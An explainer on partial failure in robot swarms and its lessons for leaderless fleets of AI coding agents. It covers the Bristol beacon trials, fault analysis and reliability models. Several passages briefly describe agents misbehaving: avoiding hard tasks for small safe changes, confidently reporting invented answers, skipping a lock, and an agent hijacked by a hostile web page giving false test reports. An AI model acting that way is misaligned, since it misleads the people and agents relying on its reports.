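# Decentralised Swarm Control and Partial Failure in Fleets of AI Agents

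## Robot swarms, AI agent fleets and the claim about graceful failure

In swarm robotics, many fairly simple robots do a job together without a central controller. Each robot reacts to what it senses nearby and to short-range signals from its neighbours, and these reactions produce the group's behaviour. The field takes its inspiration from ants, bees, wasps and termites, whose colonies keep working when they lose members. Roboticists wanted the same robustness in machines, and early papers often described it as a natural property of swarms.

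Software developers now run AI in groups too. An agent here is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and tools, and a fleet is a set of agents working at the same time on the same or related tasks. Some fleets have hundreds of members, and some have no leader. People expected that a few failures in a robot swarm would only slightly reduce its performance, and one might expect the same of agent fleets. Whether that expectation is sound depends on why it was plausible for robots and how far it has held true for them.

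### What counts as a swarm

The roboticist Erol Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, defined the field as the study of how to design large numbers of simple physical robots so that a wanted group behaviour emerges from local interactions, both among the robots and between them and their surroundings. He added five criteria:

- The robots are autonomous. They have bodies and act physically on the world, so a network of fixed sensors does not qualify.
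- They are numerous, or at least the method would work for large numbers. Şahin thought most people would accept 10 to 20 robots as a swarm.
- They are largely alike. Robot soccer teams mostly fall outside, because someone gives each player a separate role before the match.
- Each robot is relatively incapable of the task alone: either it struggles to do the job at all, or a group does it better.
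- They sense and communicate only locally.

Şahin meant these criteria to measure the degree to which a group is a swarm, and warned against using them as a checklist. "Incapable" is relative to the task and puts no limit on how complex a robot's hardware or software may be. He also allowed a global broadcast channel for loading a common program onto every robot, as long as the robots do not use it to coordinate. Every robot in a leaderless swarm can therefore run the same software.

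### What a fleet consists of

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, describes the parts of a team of AI agents. Each member is a separate session with a model, instructions, a set of tools and its own context window, which is the text available to the model as it works. Members exchange messages through mailboxes, which are files on disk, and claim work from a shared task list. One session, the lead, starts the others, assigns tasks and combines the results. The other members run on the lead's model unless the user chooses otherwise.

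A fleet can also do without a lead. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. There was no orchestrator (an agent or program that hands out tasks and collects results), and the agents did not message each other directly. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared code repository. It then did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the file. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the fleet had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

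Carlini's fleet only partly meets Şahin's criteria for a swarm. The agents all ran on the same model and mostly chose their own next task. But Carlini gave some of them special roles, such as merging duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation, and Şahin mostly excluded robot soccer teams because their roles are assigned from outside. The agents also had no bodies, and each could read the entire repository instead of sensing only its local surroundings.

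### Central control and global knowledge

Accounts of robot swarms tend to present the lack of central control and the lack of global information together. The encyclopedia article on swarm robotics from IRIDIA, a research laboratory in Brussels, rules out both. The pairing is natural for physical robots, because short-range sensors and a lack of outside infrastructure make both central control and global information hard to provide. A software system can have one without the other.

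A system has central control when one component assigns work to the others or approves their results. In the textbook chapter *Swarm Robotics*, Ben-Ari and Mondada (2018) describe central control of robots as one robot, or an external computer, coordinating all the robots and their tasks. Global knowledge is information about the state of the whole group, beyond what one member can observe.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has tried central control and global knowledge, each without the other. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company's first design had global knowledge but no central control. All agents had equal status and shared one file, where each could check what the others were doing, claim a task and update its own status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held locks too long or never released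 them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. After Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler mechanism, agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

The next design had planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which each carried out one task and ignored everything else. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. This is central control, and the workers had no global knowledge. Even the planners knew only part of what was happening, because they were not yet woken when their tasks finished, which Lin lists as a future improvement. This design worked much better, with hundreds of workers active on one project.

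Many systems have both properties or neither. In the centralised design that *InconLens* (2026) describes as among the most widely used, the orchestrator splits up the request, assigns the pieces and monitors progress, so it also has the global view. *MeshHeal* (2026) studies the opposite case, which is about as close as AI agents come to a robot swarm. Each agent in its network can exchange messages only with its neighbours, and none has a view of the whole.

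The distinction matters for failure because a group without a leader can still depend on other things. Cursor's first fleet had no leader, but its agents depended on a shared file and sometimes failed while holding the lock on it.

### How a member can fail

In a complete failure, a member of the group stops working entirely. The usual example is a robot with a dead battery, which the rest of the swarm treats like any other obstacle. Carlini saw an AI agent fail this way when a Claude instance accidentally ran a command that killed its own process.

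In a partial failure, a member loses one function but still influences the other members. If a robot's motors fail but its radio still works, for example, its neighbours continue to treat it as a member of the swarm. O'Keeffe and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated a range of such faults, including a wheel that turns at half speed, a sensor that covers only 60 degrees either side of the robot's heading, and a software hang that leaves the robot repeating its last action. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that many robot faults develop gradually, whereas earlier work had concentrated on sudden ones.

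An AI agent has partially failed when, for example, its search tool returns nothing and it reports an invented answer as confidently as a real one. In Cursor's fleet, some agents partially failed by updating the shared file without first taking the lock. *MeshHeal* uses the term "gray failures", which comes from distributed computing and refers to components that still respond but work badly. Distinguishing partial from complete failures matters in large part because robot researchers found partial ones more harmful.

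A Byzantine fault is, in principle, worse still. The faulty member behaves arbitrarily, possibly as an adversary, and the others cannot tell directly. For example, a robot might broadcast a false list of its neighbours, or an agent that has picked up instructions from a hostile web page might tell one agent that the tests passed and another that they failed. The fault need not be intentional, and an agent that mistakenly reports success may look much the same to the others as one that lies.

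A group degrades gracefully when its performance falls in proportion to the number of failed members, with no sudden collapse. If one of ten robots sweeping a field fails, the rest need about a ninth more time to finish. A fleet of sixteen agents fixing unrelated bugs would fix a sixteenth fewer after losing one agent. Şahin set a somewhat weaker requirement, that the swarm only keep operating at a lower performance.

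Whether a fleet's performance falls in proportion to the number of agents it loses depends on the task as well as on the agents. Carlini's agents divided the work easily while there were many separate failing tests. Once they turned to the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 of them did not help. A fleet in that state could lose 15 agents with almost no drop in performance, but only because the extra agents were contributing almost nothing.

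### Fault tolerance "for free"

Şahin gave four reasons why insect colonies, and by extension swarms, are hard to stop. First, another member can make up for a lost one. Second, coordination doesn't depend on a central controller that could be destroyed. Third, the individuals are simple, so less can go wrong in each one. Fourth, many sensors together pick out a signal from noise better than one does.

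Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, engineers in Bristol and Lausanne, made the boldest version of the claim in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*. They argued that a swarm has no "common-mode failure point", a single fault that can bring down the whole system, because it has no chain of command. They also argued that fault tolerance "comes for free" because a swarm consists of identical units working in parallel, whereas conventional distributed systems need a good deal of design work to achieve it. They suggested that swarms might cope with Byzantine members, and cautiously raised air traffic control as a system that might one day run on swarm principles.

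The same group was also among the first to examine the claim closely. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) complained that the literature asserted robustness far more often than it supported it. They found the word used in at least five senses: the lack of a shared failure point, the reliability of simple parts, tolerance of noise, tolerance of failed robots, and tolerance of robots whose failure works against the group. Evidence for one of these properties does not establish the others. They nonetheless repeated the "for free" claim in their conclusions.

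Robotics researchers have since backed away from this claim. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, set out to challenge the assumption that swarms are robust by default. *Anticipating Degradation* says that long-term autonomy requires an active approach, in which the system deals with faults instead of merely absorbing them. Among AI agents, fault tolerance is now a selling point of decentralised designs. *PANDA* (2026), an architecture for large groups of agents, lists it among four requirements that existing architectures meet partially or not at all. It reports that tasks survive failures of orchestration and infrastructure, but this tolerance had to be built into the system. An agent that keeps running and gets things wrong is also a different problem from a failed server.

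For a swarm or a fleet to get its tolerance free of charge, four conditions have to hold:

1. Members fail independently of one another.
2. A failed member has little influence on the rest.
3. Signals between members cannot carry a fault onward.
4. Enough working members remain to do the job.

Redundancy is valuable when failures are independent. Suppose each of three robots has a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If every failure has the same single cause, all three fail together one time in ten, and the two spare robots add no protection. Winfield and Nembrini analysed only random hardware faults, which plausibly affect one robot at a time, and set design errors aside as a separate problem. Identical robots all share any design error. AI agents have no mechanical parts to wear out, and they often share a model,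 so design errors are likely to matter more for them than random hardware faults.

A stalled robot that holds back its neighbours, or an agent that fails to release a lock, delays the others but leaves them otherwise healthy. A fault spreads when contact makes a healthy member faulty, and the Bristol robots had little opportunity to spread faults this way. Each robot periodically broadcast an "I am here" message containing its own identity and those of its immediate neighbours, and no robot forwarded it. A wrong message could make a nearby robot turn at the wrong moment, but it could not rewrite that robot's program. AI agents, by contrast, send each other text, which the receiving model uses as input for its next step, so a false statement can pass into the recipient's own report and then to whoever reads it.

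Bjerknes and Winfield worked with robots that could reach an infrared beacon only as a group, because no single robot could sense the beacon's direction. The group needed at least five robots. With fewer, the behaviour disappears however healthy the remaining robots are, so even a well-behaved swarm degrades gracefully only down to a minimum size. Counting the working members is less informative for a fleet of AI agents, because all of Cursor's equal agents could be running while none of them took on the hard parts of the project.

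### Matching robot parts to agent parts

Winfield and colleagues analysed failure part by part, so applying their reasoning to AI requires some idea of which part of an agent corresponds to which part of a robot.

| Robot part | Nearest agent part | Where the pairing is loose |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Motor | Tool use (running commands, editing files) | A motor moves one robot. A tool call can change a file that the whole fleet relies on. |
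| Sensor | Reading of context | A sensor measures the surroundings. Context mixes facts about the task with text that other agents wrote. |
| Radio | Messages and shared files | The robots' signal carries identities over a short range. Messages carry claims and requests, can reach distant members and may stay on file. |
| Controller | Model, with its instructions | The Bristol controller had three behaviours: go forward, avoid obstacles, stay with the group. Nobody can list a model's behaviours that way, and many agents may run on one model. |

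The table's rows do not show the weakest part of the comparison between robots and agents, which is whether the parts of a single unit fail independently. Winfield and colleagues assumed that a robot's parts do, arguing that their robots were assemblies of fairly self-contained subsystems. A robot with dead motors, for example, still broadcasts a correct "I am here". In an agent, one model interprets the context, chooses the tool calls and writes the messages. A broken tool can still cause only a partial failure, much as a dead motor does, but a fault in the model can affect all three functions at once, including what the agent reports about its own condition.

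## What happens to a robot swarm when one robot fails

The most detailed evidence comes from Bristol, where Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately disabled robots in a swarm of ten while it travelled to an infrared beacon. They chose this task because no robot can do it alone. The swarm moves towards the beacon only because the robots react to each other, so a failure can hurt the group both by leaving it with one fewer working robot and because the healthy robots may keep reacting to the failed one. In the trials, these continued reactions did far more damage than the loss of a working robot, because of the rules each robot follows.

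### How the swarm reaches a beacon that no robot can locate

The robots were e-pucks, small two-wheeled machines designed for teaching engineering. Each has a ring of eight infrared sensors around its body. The researchers added infrared emitters that flash 80 times a second, which lets a robot distinguish its neighbours from background light. Every robot runs the same three rules:

1. If something is too close, turn away from it.
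2. If 2.5 seconds have passed since the last such avoidance move, turn towards the centre of the swarm. The robot estimates where the centre is from the sensors that are picking up flashing light.
3. If the beacon is visible, start avoiding other robots at a slightly greater distance than usual.

The first two rules hold the group together. A robot in the middle of the swarm keeps meeting others, so its timer rarely runs out, while one that drifts off the edge meets none and turns back after 2.5 seconds. But these two rules don't give the group a direction.

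The direction comes from the third rule and from shadows. A robot's beacon sensor detects only whether the robot is lit, not the beacon's distance or bearing. But robots block the light for those behind them, so in a swarm of reasonable size, only the robots on or near the side facing the beacon are lit. The e-puck's body is transparent, so the researchers had to fit each robot with an opaque skirt to block the light.

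Nearly all of a lit robot's neighbours are on the side away from the beacon. Because it turns away from them early, its avoidance moves tend to carry it towards the beacon. Shaded robots let their neighbours come closer before turning, so they spread out less in the opposite direction. The front of the swarm therefore moves forward, which shifts the centre slightly towards the beacon, and robots at the rear head for this new centre when they next turn towards it. In the trials, a swarm of ten moved an average of 12.4 cm a minute this way.

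A lone robot has no neighbours to avoid or to cast a shadow on it, so the third rule gives it no direction. Two or three robots cast little shadow, so most of them will be lit most of the time. That is probably why small groups make no progress, but Bjerknes and Winfield found the minimum of five robots by experiment. In *Swarm Tolerance to Failure*, a blog post about the same project, Winfield (2008) also ruled out four and described five as "about the fewest".

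### Six faults and five group behaviours

A few years before the e-puck results, Winfield and Nembrini had worked out on paper how different faults would affect a related swarm. Its robots used radio to stay together. When a robot lost contact with a neighbour, it counted how many of its remaining neighbours were still in contact with the lost one. If the number was no higher than a threshold, normally two or three, the robot turned round, on the assumption that it was leaving the swarm. A robot that could see the beacon set its threshold to infinity, so any lost contact made it turn back. As in the e-puck swarm, this difference in behaviour between robots that could see the beacon and those that could not moved the whole group towards it.

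The researchers used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method in which one lists the possible faults and works out what each would do to each function of the system. They considered six faults and five group behaviours, which gives 30 combinations:

| What fails | Staying together | Keeping up a radio network | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles | Surrounding the beacon |
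| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Motors | None | None | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Radio | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Avoidance sensors | None | None | None | Minor | Minor |
| Beacon sensor | None | None | None | None | None |
| Control system | Minor | Minor | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Everything | None | None | None | None | None |

Fifteen combinations have no effect on the group, nine have a minor effect and six have a serious one. The minor effects are that a robot without a radio wanders off into the environment, and a robot without avoidance sensors may bump into an obstacle or the beacon.

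All six serious effects are forms of what Winfield and Nembrini called anchoring, in which a robot that can't move but still counts as part of the group holds the group in place. Three come from motor failure. The other three come from control system faults, which the analysis assumed would leave the robot standing still or turning on the spot. That assumption is cautious, because the control system drives forward by default, and a robot stuck in that default would soon leave the swarm and do little harm.

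Total power loss is the worst fault for the robot but the mildest for the group, because the robot stops transmitting and its neighbours drive around it. A robot with failed motors keeps transmitting, and when the group starts to move away, some of its neighbours react to the lost contact by turning back. While the group has no destination, the same robot is harmless and still works as part of the radio network, which explains the two "none" entries in the first row.

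The table counts kinds of fault, not how often each occurs, so it doesn't show that half of all failures are harmless. Winfield and Nembrini thought the motor drive was likely to be the least reliable part of the robot. If so, the most harmful fault may also be the most frequent. They also assumed that only a few robots fail, conservatively less than 5% of the swarm. Their analysis was qualitative, and they did not estimate how long an anchored swarm would be delayed. Simulations suggested that a swarm could sometimes pull free, but they left that for further study.

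### The trials with ten robots

The e-puck trials measured the delay. In this swarm, the anchoring works through infrared light instead of radio. A robot with failed motors keeps flashing, and its neighbours include those flashes when they estimate the centre of the swarm. Once the group has begun to move past it, the robots at the back have the failed robot on one side and the rest of the swarm on the other. Every time their 2.5 seconds run out, the failed robot draws them back. A robot with only one failed motor spins on the spot and has the same effect. A dead robot doesn't flash, so it stops affecting the others once they have steered around it.

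A failure of the infrared sensors falls between the two. Losing all of them is unlikely because each robot has eight, but a robot that did could drift away and become a moving obstacle. Bjerknes and Winfield found that sensor failures slowed the swarm but did not stop it from reaching the beacon.

For failures that leave a robot immobile, the measure was the swarm's self-repair time, which runs from the moment of failure until the last robot in the moving group has escaped the failed robot's influence. The swarm is slow, so it would take some time to move past even a failed robot that caused no delay. The baseline in the table is an estimate of that time. Each case had ten runs.

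| Case | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation | Mean delay beyond the baseline |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s | – |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s | 59 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s | 125 s |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 s | 417 s | 551 s |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 s (swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs) | Not given | 951 s |

The delay from one dead robot is small compared with the variation between runs, and ten runs are too few to distinguish it from no delay. One robot with failed motors caused about nine times as much delay. The difference between the two cases, 492 seconds, is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The results also varied much more when the motors failed, with some swarms breaking free fairly soon and others taking a very long time.

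With dead robots, the swarm degraded gracefully: a second failure roughly doubled a small delay, and the swarm recovered in every run. With failed motors, the swarm always recovered from one failure, but two failures caused a complete breakdown in four of ten runs. The mean self-repair time of 1,279 seconds probably understates the damage, because a swarm that never gets free has no self-repair time to include.

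The swarm also lost healthy robots when others failed. In one run, a robot at the front of the swarm lost its motors at about 450 seconds. The rest of the group got away at about 1,150 seconds, except for one healthy robot that stayed behind, circling the failed one. When two robots lost their motors, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind, even in successful runs. The swarm could therefore lose five members to two faults, leaving five, the smallest number that can still find the beacon.

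Winfield was more optimistic at first. His 2008 post describes a video of a trial in which two robots lose their motors and the other eight eventually overcome the anchoring. He called a 20% failure rate "massive" and took the result as evidence of very high fault tolerance. Bjerknes and Winfield later described a 2008 video of the same kind of trial, very possibly the same video, in which two healthy robots were trapped and only six reached the beacon. The swarm still succeeded in that run, but Winfield could not have learned from one run that four in ten would fail.

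### From a flat battery to an anchored swarm

Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) showed in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* that an ordinary flat battery can leave a robot with dead motors and working signals. They let four real e-pucks drive around until their wheels stopped, and the lights kept signalling for between about 26 and 30 minutes afterwards.

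These robots went through a long period of partial failure before their batteries died, although a dead battery is the usual example of a complete failure. The shortest of the four periods lasted about 1,550 seconds, which was longer than the mean self-repair time with two anchored robots. If the infrared emitters last about as long as the lights did, the battery may not run out in time to release the swarm.

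Timmis and colleagues also simulated the Bristol algorithm with ten robots and ten runs per case. All the faults occurred 100 seconds into the run. The failed robots could not move but could still signal, although the paper sometimes calls them completely failed. Without faults, the swarm came within 5 cm of the beacon after about 600 seconds. It took about 700 seconds with one failed robot and 850 with two. With three, it never arrived, and the healthy robots gathered around the failed ones.

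The simulated swarm tolerated more failures than the real one, which often stopped after two. Both stopped with more than the minimum of five healthy robots, with seven left in the simulation and eight in the Bristol trials. A shortage of working robots therefore can't explain the breakdown, and counting them would have made the swarm seem healthier than it was.

### Swarms that do other jobs

Anchoring also occurs in swarms that have no beacon to reach. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated groups of 25 to 60 robots modelled on young locusts. The robots only had to end up moving in the same direction. Each robot steers to keep a preferred distance *d* from every neighbour it can see. A neighbour at distance *r* exerts a pull proportional to (*r* − *d*)/*r*², which draws the robot closer when the neighbour is too far away and pushes it away when the neighbour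 is too close.

When a healthy robot moves away from a stuck neighbour, the formula pulls it back. In one set of tests, the simulated robots could see 19 cm and kept good order at preferred distances of roughly 9.5 to 12 cm. At those settings, the pull increases with distance up to the limit of the robot's sight, so it is strongest just before the healthy robot would get free.

The researchers measured how closely the healthy robots' headings matched. As the proportion of stuck robots rose, the healthy ones took longer to align, and some groups never did. The same proportion of failures appeared to disrupt larger groups more.

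These results support the Bristol finding on anchoring. The simulated robots influenced each other just by being visible, without a radio or a flashing light. A moving robot can't easily tell that a neighbour has stopped, since its own motion changes everything it sees. A robot with no power at all would therefore anchor this kind of swarm as firmly as one with broken motors. Complete failure had only a mild effect in Bristol because a robot there needed power to count as a member of the group.

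A failed robot can also get in the way of the others. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (Aina, Bagheri and Goldman, 2025), three real robots carried pellets out of a narrow tunnel while a fourth, switched off, lay across the middle. The robots were 32 cm long and the tunnel was about 48 cm wide, so the switched-off robot blocked most of it. With the ordinary controller, the working robots kept colliding with it, abandoned trips and spent more time resting. In one run they accidentally pushed it further in, towards the digging site, where it obstructed them more.

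The alternative controller recorded where in the tunnel each robot had bumped into others. Repeated contacts at one spot suggested a stationary robot, and a robot on its way home would then push the obstacle towards the exit. Over 30 minutes, the group with this controller collected nearly twice as many pellets. Aina and colleagues ran only three trials with each controller, all with a dead robot, so the experiment shows how much the group gained by dealing with the obstruction but not how much the failure reduced collection overall.

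Simulations in *Anticipating Degradation* help separate the effect of a fault from the effect of where it happens. Groups of 5, 10 or 20 robots collected items and took them back to a base while dirt or wear gradually disabled some robots' motors or sensors. In an open arena, ten robots that knew their own positions collected a median of ten items each when none failed. When motor faults affected 20% to 60% of the group, the failed robots collected almost nothing, but the median for the healthy robots stayed between nine and eleven.

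The result was very different when the arena had corridors and the robots could find their position only through a chain of neighbours leading back to the base. When two of ten robots had motor faults, the healthy robots' median fell from four items to zero. A robot stuck in a corridor can block the way, and robots that depend on a failed one for their position can be stranded. Twenty robots in the same setting lost almost nothing when the same proportion had motor faults, presumably because there were enough of them to keep the chain connected. Some failures even helped, because robots that broke down outside the corridors reduced the traffic inside them and let the rest progress faster.

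Recent work with learned controllers looks more reassuring. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, trained a neural network to adjust how strongly robots head for a goal, spread out or switch roles. They then made some of the robots fail during three simulated tasks:

- In foraging, the total amount of food delivered kept rising, at a slower rate.
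- When the swarm had to pass through a corridor and form a circle again, the error in its shape jumped and then shrank as the remaining robots rearranged themselves.
- In search and rescue, the communication network between the robots weakened without breaking apart.

However, Jin and colleagues compared these failures by number, not by kind, so their results don't show whether a robot that stopped moving but kept signalling would do more harm than a dead one, which was the difference that mattered in Bristol.

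*Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) describes a patrolling algorithm that also degraded gracefully. Its robots divide an area among themselves, and when some failed, the others redrew their areas. Patrolling performance is usually measured by how long each place goes without a visit. This measure stayed stable when adjusted for the number of robots still patrolling, so performance fell in proportion to the losses.

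Patrolling differs from the Bristol task in that one robot can do it alone, only more slowly. This difference probably matters a great deal. Bjerknes and Winfield call such work parallel and contrast it with teamwork, in which the behaviour exists only when several robots interact. In parallel work, a healthy robot has little reason to react to a failed one unless the two share a narrow space or a chain of position signals. In teamwork, the robots do the job by reacting to one another, and a faulty member can disrupt those reactions.

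### Influence after failure

The results fit a general rule that the harm a failed robot does depends less on how much of it has broken than on how much it still influences the other robots. It can influence them by sending a signal, being visible, blocking a passage or supplying something they need. Switching off a faulty robot removes its influence in the e-puck swarm, but would not help the visual flock and could leave a permanent obstacle in a tunnel.

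The evidence supports the rule much better as an explanation of the beacon task than as a law about swarms. The measured self-repair times all come from one algorithm and ten robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield accepted that their analysis of self-repair was specific to that algorithm. They expected the same problem in other swarms, but argued that one counterexample was enough to cast doubt on the general claim that swarms are robust. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show how common anchoring is, because they picked a task in which every robot's progress depends on its neighbours' positions.

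## Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

All the Bristol trials used ten robots, so Bjerknes and Winfield needed a mathematical model to estimate how reliable a larger swarm would be. A larger swarm has more spare robots, but more of its robots also break down in any given hour. Reliability is the probability that the swarm keeps working, which engineers calculate from the probability that each robot fails. The result depends heavily on what counts as a working swarm.

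### When one working robot is enough

The simplest model treats the robots as spares for one another. Suppose each robot fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the swarm works as long as at least one robot does. The reliability of *N* robots is then

R = 1 − p^N

Every extra robot makes the swarm more reliable.

Winfield and Nembrini set out this formula but rejected it because, under it, a swarm of ten robots still works when nine have failed, and a lone robot can't find the beacon. They also considered a load-sharing model, in which each failure puts more strain on the remaining parts and makes the next failure more likely, as when an aircraft flies on three of its four engines. But a failed robot in the beacon swarm doesn't give the others extra work, except that they may have to run for longer. They thought the model might suit swarms that sort or carry objects.

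### When one motor failure is enough to stop the swarm

Their three-state model allows for partial failure. Each robot is working, has failed motors (probability *p*1) or is completely dead (probability *p*6). The numbers come from their list of six faults. The reliability is

R = (1 − p1)^N − p6^N

The first term is the probability that no robot has failed motors. That includes the case in which every robot is dead, so the second term subtracts it. The swarm therefore counts as working if no robot has failed motors and at least one robot is alive. Adding a robot makes it less likely that all of them are dead, but more likely that at least one has failed motors.

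These two effects produce a best swarm size. Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

N = ln[ln p6 / ln(1 − p1)] / ln[(1 − p1) / p6]

For *p*6 = 0.1 and *p*1 = 0.001, this is 7.74 divided by 2.30, or about 3.4 robots. A swarm of three is very slightly better than a swarm of four.

Winfield and Nembrini admitted that this result might look meaningless and attached a "health warning" to it. They concluded only that a swarm big enough to show the group behaviours they wanted is bigger than the most reliable size, and that designers should concentrate on preventing motor failures.

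The warning was justified. The formula understates reliability in one respect, since the real swarm of ten recovered every time a single robot lost its motors, and overstates it in another, since it treats one live robot as enough to do the job. How much reliability falls beyond the best swarm size also depends on how rare motor failures are. With the original numbers, it falls only from 0.996 with three robots to 0.990 with ten. If the probability of motor failure, *p*1, is 0.01 instead, 40 robots have a reliability of just 0.67. Winfield and Nembrini expected motor failures to be much rarer than total failures, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the motor drive was probably the robot's least reliable part.

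### Requiring a minimum number of working robots

Winfield and Nembrini suggested that future work try a k-out-of-N model, in which a system of *N* members works as long as at least *k* of them do, but they did not know how to determine *k*. Bjerknes and Winfield used trials to estimate *k* for such a model, which they presented at a symposium in Lausanne in 2010.

Let 1/λ be the average lifetime of a robot. The probability that a robot is still working after time *t* is then s = e^(−λt), and the swarm's reliability is

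R = Σ C(N, i) · s^i · (1 − s)^(N − i), summed from i = k to i = N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*, so each term is the probability that exactly *i* robots are working. The exponential implies a constant failure rate, so a robot that has run for hours is no more likely to fail in the next minute than a new one.

Bjerknes and Winfield used an average robot lifetime of eight hours. That figure comes from *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003), a study of failures in 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. The e-pucks may have been less reliable because their battery connectors were poorly designed, but nobody had systematic data on them.

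With *k* = 5, the minimum for the beacon task, and *N* = 10, the formula gives a reliability of 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300. Doubling the swarm to 20 robots, with *k* unchanged, raises the reliability after 200 minutes from 0.92 to above 0.9999. According to the formula, a large enough swarm could run reliably for any length of time.

Bjerknes and Winfield rejected that conclusion because the calculation covers only how many robots are working and leaves out self-repair time, the time the swarm takes to get free of failed robots.

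### Why self-repair takes longer in a larger swarm

Bjerknes and Winfield derived how self-repair time changes with swarm size:

1. The swarm's speed falls as its size grows: v = C/√N, where C is a constant. This law came from Bjerknes's earlier analysis of the algorithm. A plausible reason is that the drive towards the beacon comes from the robots at the front edge. In a round swarm, the number at the edge grows only as √N.
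2. The swarm's diameter grows as d = D√N, where D is another constant, because its area is proportional to the number of robots.
3. A robot can fail anywhere between the front and the back, so the swarm has to travel half its diameter on average to leave it behind.

The self-repair time is therefore

t = (d/2) / v = (D/2C) · N

A swarm with four times as many robots is twice as wide and half as fast, so it takes four times as long to repair itself. In the trials with one motor failure among ten robots, self-repair took a mean of 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

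A larger swarm takes longer to recover from a failure and has more robots that can fail while it recovers. The expected number of failures during one repair so grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, while the number it can tolerate grows at most in proportion to its size. Bjerknes and Winfield set the minimum number of working robots (*k*) at 90% of the swarm (*N*), because a swarm of ten always recovered from one motor failure but often did not recover from two.

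The table shows the result of putting these values into the k-out-of-N formula, with *t* equal to the self-repair time.

| Robots | Self-repair time | Failures tolerated | Failures expected in that time (8-hour lifetime) | Reliability (8-hour lifetime) | Reliability (24-hour lifetime) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 15 min | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 29 min | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
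| 40 | 59 min | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 70 | 103 min | 7 | 13.5 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Each reliability figure is the chance that a swarm starting with every robot working loses no more than a tenth of its robots during one self-repair time. The chance of completing a long journey would be lower, since the swarm may have to repair itself many times along the way.

Raising the robots' average lifetime from 8 to 24 hours lets the swarm grow from 20 robots to 70 while keeping a reliability of about 0.9. Bjerknes and Winfield call the increase in lifetime four-fold, but it is three-fold.

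The expected share of robots that fail during one repair reaches the share the swarm can tolerate when the swarm's size equals (1/λ) · ln(N/k) divided by the repair time per robot. That size is about 35 robots with an 8-hour lifetime and 104 with a 24-hour lifetime. Swarms much larger than this are nearly certain to fail.

### How sensitive the result is to its assumptions

The least certain number is *k*. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledged that a share measured with ten robots might not hold for larger swarms. Timmis and colleagues simulated a swarm that tolerated two failures, but it also had only ten robots. If a swarm of any size could lose a fifth of its members, the reliability of 40 robots would be 0.96 instead of 0.51, but that of 100 robots would still be only about 0.1.

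In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied the radio-based algorithm that the e-puck version was derived from. They used model checking, in which software checks every possible state of a simplified system, to test whether healthy robots would always regain contact with the group. They found that this holds in a swarm of any size as long as fewer than a third of the robots are faulty.

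That supports using a fixed share for *k*, but staying connected is easier than travelling to a beacon and is barely affected by motor failures. The model's arena was also fixed at 25 cells. Adding robots made it more crowded without making the swarm wider, so the growing distances behind the Bristol result could not arise.

The share of faulty agents a swarm can tolerate also varies with the task and the fault. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, put the limit at 50% for robots that jointly carry an object and average their neighbours' chosen directions. In one example from *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023), a swarm of 25 simulated delivery robots tolerated two that could not pick up items and three that could not communicate. It did not tolerate even one that picked up items but could not deliver them,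 because items had to arrive in a fixed order and a missing one held up the rest.

The repair time is uncertain too. The derivation covers only the time to travel past a failed robot, which for ten robots was about 328 of the 879 seconds. Anchoring delayed the swarm for the remaining 551 seconds, and Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that this delay also grows in proportion to *N*. But a failed robot's infrared signal has a limited range, so the delay might stay about the same in a larger swarm. In that case 40 robots would need about 31 minutes instead of 59, and their reliability would be 0.90.

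The speed law is specific to this algorithm. If speed did not fall as the swarm grew, repair time would grow only as √N, and the swarm would reach its limit at about 120 robots instead of 35.

The eight-hour lifetime also understates how long a robot runs before its motors fail, because it counts faults of every kind. Carlson and Murphy traced 42% of failures in field robots to the platform. If only those failures left a robot unable to move, the average time before one occurred would be roughly 19 hours. Bjerknes and Winfield described their partially failed robots as the worst case.

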